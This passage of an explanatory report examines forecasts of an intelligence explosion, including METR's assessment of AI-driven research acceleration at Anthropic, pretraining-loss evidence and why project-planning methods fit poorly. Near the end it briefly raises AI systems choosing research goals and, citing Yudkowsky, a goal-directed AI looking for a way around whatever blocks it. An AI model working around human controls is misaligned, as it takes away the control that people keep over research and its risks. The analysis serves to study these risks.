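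This is the curve that an exponent of 2 produces, but the system's reliability has only risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%. Engineers use a similar measure, the mean time between failures. Few real systems become perfectly reliable, but perfect reliability at a particular kind of task is not absurd in the way that infinite intelligence is.

Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole that had a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates and that different coordinates would remove it. No choice of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre. An infinite time between failures is like the singularity at the event horizon, because it comes from the choice of measure and disappears when someone measures the percentage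 of correct answers instead.

METR's time horizon behaves much like a mean time between failures. Suppose that in every hour of work, a system has a 1% chance of making a mistake that ruins the task. It will then complete half of its 69-hour tasks, so its time horizon is 69 hours. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the time horizon rises to 693 hours, and if the chance falls to zero, the time horizon is infinite. Such a system could do the kinds of task in METR's benchmark reliably at any length. It might still be uncreative or slow to learn, and other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing power. (METR's tasks also stop at 16 hours of human work, so the current benchmark could not measure such long horizons.)

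Another drawback of using the time horizon to predict an asymptote is that it measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, not how fast it works. A rising time horizon is therefore little reason to expect the generation time to shrink towards zero.

Effective compute is a less obvious case. AI's performance may level off on problems whose answers a computer can't check, so effective compute could become infinite in the model while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work. Anyone who gives a date for infinite A therefore needs to say what A measures. Switching to a measure with a maximum, such as a percentage, removes the asymptote, whereas taking a logarithm does not.

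### From acceleration to plateau

A plateau is the closest thing to an end that a real intelligence explosion could have. Ord thinks one plausible course has four phases:

1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and capability doubles at a steady pace.
2. **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is super-exponential.
3. **Machine-speed exponential.** The generation time reaches its floor, and capability doubles at a new, much faster pace.
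4. **Plateau.** Capability approaches a ceiling and growth dies away.

In the example with a one-month floor, the acceleration ends at month 46.5 and the machine-speed phase begins. Suppose capability, A, also has a ceiling, K, at a million times its starting level. A standard way to add a ceiling to exponential growth is the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. The percentage growth rate is then 90% of its full value when A is a tenth of K, 50% when A is half of K, and 10% when A is nine-tenths of K. Capability would reach half the ceiling about 15 months after the acceleration ended, and growth would then fade gradually, with no particular day on which it stopped.

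This sequence depends on each loop multiplying capability by about the same factor. If each loop added a fixed amount instead, capability in the third phase would rise in a straight line. Ord also points out that the acceleration has to weaken before the second phase ends, because the growth rate levels off as it approaches its new value. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the middle of that phase would predict too much growth afterwards.

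Nobody knows how high the ceiling on intelligence is. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead, and would lose some games from a bad enough starting position. Energy could impose a lower ceiling, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits far below the best that physics allows. Training data may also lack information that people rarely write down. The first self-improving AI might stop improving much earlier because of some weakness, such as producing successors that are too complicated to improve.

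Most of these ceilings are far below the perfectly rational or nearly all-knowing machine that forecasters sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would produce. Two explosions that started from different designs might also end at different levels. A plateau may not be permanent either, since if the limit came from silicon, for instance, a new kind of chip could restart growth. The equations built on Jones's model leave all this out, because in them diminishing returns can slow growth but never stop it.

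### What measurements can reveal

Ord draws two cautions from this analysis. First, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the equation. Whether the curve has an asymptote depends on how AI will improve at every future level of capability. Weak returns now could become much stronger later, and strong returns could fade. In the table above, for example, the versions with and without a floor are identical for the first 46.5 months.

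An exponent above 1 over some range is still evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is evidence against it. Ord would also look at whether the exponent is rising or falling and how far the generation time can shrink. In the example, an observer who knew that new chips take at least a month to make could have predicted the floor years in advance. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for later training on problems with checkable answers. But if the true values are close to a threshold, even good measurements will probably be too rough to show which side of it they fall on.

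The second caution is that AI research could become dangerously fast without any singularity, for instance through a constant tenfold speed-up. Safety work, company deliberations and government responses might not speed up as much. With a tenfold speed-up, AI would make five years' worth of progress during a six-month safety review. Each new model might also be a much bigger jump from the last, leaving society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before it had to deal with very powerful ones.

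## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The figure had stayed flat for the company's first four years and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. But Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and such a gain does not speed up research by the same factor.

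### Code, productivity and research speed

In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that staff would otherwise have skipped. If nobody thought the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time, Anthropic did not gain four years' worth of progress.

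Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half on other work, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions. If AI made the coding instant, the researcher could finish twice as many projects, containing twice as much code. For the amount of code to rise eightfold, AI would also have to speed up the other work, or each project would have to contain more code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, discusses this kind of bottleneck in a post about Anthropic's figure, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the post's assumptions and conclusion. A commenter on the post described something like the second possibility, more code per project. The commenter's team could test more product ideas than before, but found good ones about as often.

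In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar complaints about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

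Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, which is a share of the work rather than a speedup. If Claude did that share instantly and didn't affect the rest, research and development would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's share still takes time.

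### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed of progress itself, and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment in detail.

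The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

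Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at the public models in METR's data could see one jump, at Mythos, with progress at the same rate before and after it. The unreleased models rule that out because their scores rise too steeply after the jump. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. On that reading, Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but part of the 1.9 figure comes from a single large step that may not recur.

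METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Other factors probably played a larger part when the speed-up began in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone has raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure the way dprkay checked the 1.9 figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to Ajeya Cotra, who is at METR but did not work on the assessment, the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

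Anthropic may have had reasons to prefer either answer. Investors may like fast progress, and Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is reached when AI plausibly doubles the pace. The company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in a private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed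 an early warning threshold.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

AI progress comes partly from more training compute, and using AI to write code does not make that compute grow faster. If compute and better algorithms each contribute half of the growth in effective compute, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, or two and a half times as fast if they contribute two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for other causes of the speed-up.

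Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, so if the compute for experiments stays fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace would then take four times the labour. The table applies this rule to several increases in labour.

| Research labour multiplied by | Speed-up in algorithms | Overall speed-up if algorithms drive half of progress | Overall speed-up if they drive two-thirds |
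|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

So even if the staff polled in March were right that they were producing four times as much, overall progress would have been only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is a tenfold increase in labour, as if every researcher could do ten days of work each day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams waste effort on coordination and duplicated work.

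Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the tenfold figure. The match isn't strong confirmation, because such self-reports are unreliable and the tenfold figure depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu's data support opposite conclusions about that. If labour replaces compute more easily than Cotra assumes, a smaller increase would have been enough, but if it barely replaces compute, no increase would have been enough.

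### Could a new training method explain it?

The best rival explanation of Anthropic's acceleration is reinforcement learning, a stage of training that has a model practise on problems and strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When these models appeared in 2024, AI progress sped up on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined. The exception was an index based on a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work, which may be why progress there continued at a steady rate.

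The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast, overtook the others and so set the industry's best scores. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they too began to improve about twice as fast. Each company sped up once, so the industry's best scores did not speed up twice, to four times the original rate. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later.

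Trends that combine several companies are easy to misread. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributes the faster growth in leading AI companies' combined revenue largely to Anthropic becoming a bigger part of the total. Combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

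The cause of an acceleration can also change over time, and METR thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now. Reinforcement learning may have started the speed-up, and AI assistance may have sustained it through 2026 as the easy gains ran out. This is plausible, but OpenAI's faster progress after 2024 continued along a roughly straight line while AI agents were too weak to help much, so a new training method can apparently sustain a higher rate without them. The public scores fit both explanations, so the case for AI as the main cause depends heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

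### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A different kind of evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, which meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and 0.156 per year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

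If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. The faster fall doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast, or its models seven times as capable. Nobody knows how to convert a change in perplexity into an amount of research.

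gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated human ideas and then used chips it had been unable to use well, loss would fall steeply for a while. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation to beat. It also makes a prediction. Once OpenAI has used up the backlog, loss should fall more slowly again.

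The sharp change in loss is also absent from two broader measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use a long written answer. A model can get much better at predicting the next word without improving as much at using thousands of words to solve a problem. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

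Capability can also rise without a change in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and still calls loss an excellent research tool, because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But OpenAI's record is weaker evidence than METR's assessment of how much AI contributes to research, because it shows that something changed in early 2026 but not who or what did the work.

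### What AI can do in research

Tests of AI on research tasks give more direct evidence about its contribution, and the results depend heavily on how clearly defined the task is. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

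In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

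Anthropic has also tried to test research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test included only moments when they had gone wrong.

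Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at its staff's everyday coding work. On the most open-ended problems, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another instance of Claude judged the sessions, and counted one as a success only if Claude had clearly done the task without needing corrections. Anthropic reports that Claude is still far behind skilled people at choosing which goals to pursue.

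This is compatible with METR's finding of a large speed-up, because a model that falls short of an employee on a whole project can still save that employee days on the parts it does well. But it does suggest that people still do much of the work that limits the pace. METR likewise concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

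### Is the speed-up compounding?

According to Cotra, if each gain speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR's measurement fits a single doubling of speed equally well, because it only compares two periods. A company that became twice as fast in October 2025 and never accelerated again would produce the same result.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats faster progress and an intelligence explosion as separate questions. After reading METR's findings, Davidson expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than before, and other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Davidson became only moderately more confident that automation would lead to an explosion. An explosion would require the feedback loop between AI and AI research to keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute, and Davidson examines each step of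 that loop.

Better AI seems to add much more research labour than Davidson had thought, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores brought a large increase in useful work. How much that labour adds to total research effort is less certain. A doubling of progress from extra labour is hard to reconcile with the view that scarce compute already makes extra labour nearly useless. But compute could still become the limit at three or five times the old speed, and many better algorithms may work only at ever larger scales. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details are redacted.

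The last link is from research effort back to better AI. Sceptics who credit Anthropic's acceleration to reinforcement learning have to accept that a given amount of research produced more progress than expected. Such higher returns to research would make an explosion more likely once AI does supply the labour. But they could have come from one unusually good idea that researchers can't repeat, in which case they imply little about the next idea.

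The two periods that METR compared can't settle this, but a third could help. If Anthropic's scores rise faster again in 2027, while its training compute grows no faster and people do less of the work, compounding will be a much better explanation than it is now. Even then, the scores would show only that the feedback had been strong enough to sustain the acceleration so far, and the acceleration might not continue.

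## Which assumptions of project forecasting hold, and which fail?

If Anthropic doubled its speed once in late 2025 and never accelerates again, planners can halve the time they allow for the remaining work. If the speedup compounds, planning is harder because each piece of finished work changes the pace of the work after it. Some standard forecasting methods work much better than others in this case.

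### How planners forecast a project

Most planners begin by listing the work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) judges the schedules of federal programmes by the criteria in its *Ten Best Practices*. Under these criteria, a reliable schedule includes every activity that the objectives require, puts the activities in order, and uses historical data to estimate how long each will take. Managers also measure progress against a baseline, an agreed version of the schedule that they change only through a controlled process.

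Planners use the list to find the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that depend on one another. Suppose a bridge's foundations take six months, the steel takes nine months to make, and assembly takes four months once both are ready. The foundations and steel can be made at the same time, so the bridge takes 13 months. Finishing the foundations sooner wouldn't help, because they have three months to spare, but saving a week on the steel would open the bridge a week earlier.

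Schedules like this tend to be too optimistic. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people underestimate the time and cost of their plans, which is called the planning fallacy. People concentrate on the details of their own project (the "inside view") and neglect how similar projects turned out (the "outside view"). Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Some of the error is deliberate, because planners who understate costs are more likely to win approval.

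As a remedy, Flyvbjerg recommends reference class forecasting, which Kahneman and Tversky devised. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how their results varied, and places the new project within that range. Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed they needed another 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. About 40% had given up, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

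Another method predicts the cost of a technology. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Forecasters call the resulting line an experience curve. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, the 2,000th unit costs 80% as much as the 1,000th, and the 4,000th costs 64% as much.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the law on 51 products and technologies. They used data up to a past date to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Experience curves usually did about as well as the simpler assumption that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Total production of most of the products grew exponentially at a steady rate, so it made little difference whether forecasts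 were based on total production or on time. In the simplest model of the errors, forecasts based on five yearly changes in cost have errors about five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead.

### The Human Genome Project

Ordinary planning can also cope with tools that improve during the work. The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, aimed to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its planners told the US Congress that it would cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005. It finished in April 2003 and cost $2.7 billion, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003).

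The Human Genome Project's plan depended on better tools from the start. The US National Science Foundation's chart *Image* gives the early cost of sequencing as about $10 a letter. At that price, reading every letter once would have cost $30 billion, ten times the budget. By 2001 the cost had fallen to between 10 and 20 cents a letter. In 1998, the project had still needed a two- to threefold improvement to meet its goals, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Sequencing Technologies*. Oak Ridge's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals* gives the target as 500 million letters a year at under 25 cents each, which the project had exceeded by November 2002, with over 1,400 million at under 9 cents.

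None of this changed how many letters a human genome contains. The planners also had a technical definition of "finished" sequence, which allowed fewer than one error in 10,000 letters and no gaps except where existing technology couldn't read the DNA reliably. That exception made the definition slightly flexible. The sequence announced in 2003 covered 92% of the genome, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, and another consortium didn't fill the remaining gaps until 2022. But even in 2003, people could check whether the work met the standard.

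The faster machines came from a deliberate effort to develop better technology, to which the DNA sequences contributed little. If somebody had given the project an extra chromosome's sequence in 1995, its machines would have run no faster. The project's tools were improving, but by Yudkowsky's proposed test for feedback, it had hardly any feedback from its output.

### Six assumptions

The table compares the genome project with an intelligence explosion on six assumptions that planners usually make.

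| Assumption | Human Genome Project | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| The plan specifies the end state | Yes, with some allowance for unreadable DNA | No agreed end state |
| Planners can estimate the work needed | Yes, by counting letters | Only very roughly |
| The speed of work doesn't depend on its output | Nearly true | False by definition |
| Work stops at completion | Yes, for this project | No, and it may be at its fastest then |
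| Past projects are comparable | Hardly any at the start | Disputed |
| The planners remain in charge | Yes | True in 2026, but uncertain later |

A forecast can hold even if one of its assumptions fails. The genome project had no good reference class, because biologists had never attempted anything as large, and many doubted that it could meet its schedule. It finished early because its planners could count the remaining letters of DNA and measure the cost of each.

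AI researchers have no such count, and they disagree about whether AGI could serve as the end state. A forecaster can still estimate how many years of work at the present pace separate today's AI from some milestone, but the estimate is a guess about research that nobody has done yet.

AI systems might also choose a route that human planners wouldn't have listed. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving system to prefer quick investments to slow ones such as building chip plants. An investment that adds 0.1% an hour to a system's resources, with the gains reinvested each time, multiplies them more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that multiplies them by 100 in that time. If AI directed the research, it could therefore move the critical path away from the slow steps that human planners had expected to set the pace, as long as the quick gains lasted.

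A forecast for a bridge can end when the bridge opens, because the construction crew's work is done. But an AI system that reaches a milestone can start work on its successor the same day. If feedback is strong, the researchers are also more productive by then than at any earlier time, so a forecast that ends at the milestone leaves out the period of fastest change.

At AI companies in 2026, people still set the research goals and can decide to stop. Fermi's team could likewise stop the first reactor by pushing the control rod back in. But Yudkowsky points out that an AI system with goals, unlike uranium, may look for a way around whatever is blocking it. This doesn't show that people will lose control. But if AI systems ever choose the research goals, forecasters will have to predict those choices, and people's earlier plans may be a poor guide.

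### Ten years of work at a changing speed

Suppose that an AI milestone needs ten years of work at today's pace. Let p stand for the progress so far, measured in years at that pace, so that p is 0 now and 10 at the milestone. Adding up the time that each small piece of work takes, as in the earlier formula for t*, gives the total for any amount of work W:

T = ∫ dp/speed, from p = 0 to p = W

If the speed never changes, ten years of work takes ten years. If the speed jumps to 1.7 times today's and stays there, the work takes 5.9 years. (METR's assessment implies that AI has already had an effect of about that size on progress at Anthropic.)

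With feedback, the speed depends on p. In a weak version, speed is 1 + p/10, so research is twice as fast when it reaches the milestone. In a strong version, speed is e^(p/4), which doubles with every 2.8 years' worth of progress. The table also shows the results if the milestone turns out to need twice as much work.

| Speed of work | Years for 10 years of work | Years for 20 years of work | Added by the extra work |
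|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Fixed at 1.7 times | 5.9 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| Weak feedback, 1 + p/10 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| Strong feedback, e^(p/4) | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

At constant speed, a forecaster who estimates half the true amount of work also estimates half the true time. Under strong feedback, the same mistake makes the forecast less than four months too short, because research is already going 12 times as fast as today when it passes the original milestone, and is still accelerating. If the work would take W years at today's speed, the total time under strong feedback is 4(1 − e^(−W/4)) years, which stays below four however large W is. Under weak feedback the total is 10 ln(1 + W/10) years, so the amount of work still matters a good deal.

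In the strong version, being wrong by a factor of two in either direction about the strength of feedback, which the 4 in the formula sets, matters much more than being wrong about the amount of work by the same factor. If feedback is half as strong, so that speed is e^(p/8), ten years of work takes 5.7 years instead of 3.7. If it is twice as strong, the work takes 2.0 years. The date is still hard to predict because existing estimates of feedback strength disagree about whether progress would accelerate at all. Early results wouldn't help much either, since after one calendar year research would have progressed by 1.05 years under weak feedback and 1.15 under strong feedback.

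GAO advises managers to update a schedule with actual progress, which usually corrects a bad first estimate. Under strong feedback, 55% of the ten years' work is complete after three calendar years. A manager who extrapolated from the average pace so far would expect the rest to take 2.4 years. One who used the latest speed, by then four times the original, would expect 1.1 years. The rest actually takes eight months. To forecast this correctly, the manager would have to estimate how fast the speed was rising.

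The strong version can't hold forever, because it makes progress infinite after four years. If chips, experiments or training time stop the acceleration once research is ten times as fast as today, the first ten years of work still take about 3.7 years, but the next ten take a full year instead of 0.3. The amount of work starts to matter again once the speed stops rising.

### Can past growth serve as a reference class?

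A forecaster who can't measure feedback directly might look at how similar changes went in the past. Flyvbjerg warns that this method may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that a suitable reference class of past cases is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Both warnings apply to an intelligence explosion. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether these problems are serious enough to rule the method out.

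Yudkowsky bases his case on a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. While the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to keep inflation moderate, economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, a pattern called the Phillips curve. When the bank let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the pattern shifted. Lucas concluded that a past pattern is a poor guide to a new policy if the policy changes what caused the pattern, and that forecasters should model those causes instead.

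Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He once asked Kurzweil why a graph of computing power followed the same trend even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going, and suggested that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. Human engineers produced each doubling, so engineers who worked much faster should speed up the trend.

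He imagines minds that think a million times as fast as people. They would complete a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and the 2,400 years between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing would take them less than 21 hours. It would be odd to predict that they would need the usual 18 months to design their next computers. But only their thinking would be faster, so they would still have to wait for factories and experiments. The example is therefore good evidence that the old trend would break, but it gives little indication of how far.

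Wright's law withstands this criticism better than a trend over time, because it ties progress to production rather than to time. But Lafond and colleagues assumed in their tests that future production was known, and deliberately set aside the possibility that lower costs cause higher production. That effect is central to an intelligence explosion, because making AI researchers cheaper leads to more research.

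A forecaster can include the feedback by applying the experience curve to research. The returns ratio that Eth and Davidson estimate is the exponent of an experience curve with total research in place of total production. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of total research, the exponent is about 0.3, which is too low for an explosion. For the feedback to accelerate, costs would have to fall by more than half with each doubling. Lucas's argument supports this type of model, and a forecaster can check it against past data.

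Hanson distrusts models that rely on quantities nobody has measured well. He argues that concepts such as "cognitive reinvestment" are easy to invent, and that people should first test them where data are plentiful. He also notes that people who reject the outside view always have a reason why their case is exceptional, as investors did during the dot-com boom.

His own reference class is the history of economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that the population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years. The farming population doubled every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles every 15 or so. Growth therefore became about 250 times as fast at the first change and 60 times as fast at the second. Each change took much less time than a single doubling had taken before it. This pattern is the source of Hanson's guess that the economy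 might come to double in between a week and a month. (Dividing 15 years by his own factors gives about three weeks to three months.)

Hanson's outside view thus forecasts a break from business as usual, and it gives a rough idea of when. The economy doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era, and it has doubled ten times since industry began, so another change may already be overdue. Hanson admits that it would be foolish to rely on such patterns with confidence, but thinks it would be equally foolish to ignore them.

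The reference class for this forecast is too small. Flyvbjerg's method requires enough past cases to show how results vary, and Hanson has two reasonably documented changes and perhaps two earlier, more speculative ones. Two cases are enough to show that growth can jump by a large factor, but not to establish how likely the next jump is or how large it will be.

Other reference classes give different answers. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson observed that tools have often helped to improve one another, but that these bursts of improvement usually ended quickly, and at most three in history substantially changed the growth of the world economy. By that standard, any particular burst is very unlikely to lead to a takeoff. Kurzweil would choose Moore's law as the reference class. Yudkowsky also mentions an online commenter who chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of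 which had come true.

Yudkowsky takes this disagreement as a sign that people are extrapolating too far. The outside view works for this year's Christmas shopping because it is very similar to last year's. It should work less well when a new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. That is true of research by AI, since human minds did the research in every earlier case, but not of new railways, which people all build in much the same way.

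Yudkowsky has the better argument on this point, because a trend from when humans did the research can't show what will happen once AI does most of it. But he conceded that his 2013 model made only vague, qualitative predictions. Hanson's complaint about poorly measured quantities still applies to later estimates, although the remedy is better measurement of the feedback, which more historical precedents can't provide.

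### Where project methods still work

Most of the assumptions hold for the physical parts of AI development. A data centre has a site, a planned capacity and an opening date, and improvements in the models it runs don't make it larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used permits and visible construction progress to forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would open its first phase in March 2026 and be fully operational by September 2027. It put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

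Forecasters also have a usable reference class for building AI data centres. The largest centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI tracks.

The planning fallacy applies to data centres too. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centres, with a combined capacity of 16 gigawatts, that developers planned to complete that year. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the firm expected 30 to 50% of the projects to be delayed. Up to 11 of the 16 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Since construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, projects that hadn't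 started by then would have to be built unusually fast to open in 2026.

Outsiders can check particular sites in the same way. One Texas campus for OpenAI was due to have ten buildings by late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* reported that in early April, satellite images showed six cleared plots, with signs of building on only one. The companies denied that their projects were late. Epoch AI judged in *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* that OpenAI's $500 billion building programme still had time to finish by 2029. It named finance, equipment and local opposition as the main risks, which any very large construction project faces.

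Chip plants suit the same methods, because a company can specify a plant's output and list the buildings and machines it needs. If an intelligence explosion needed new plants, ordinary construction schedules would help set its minimum generation time. AI might speed up design, but the plants would still need equipment and power.

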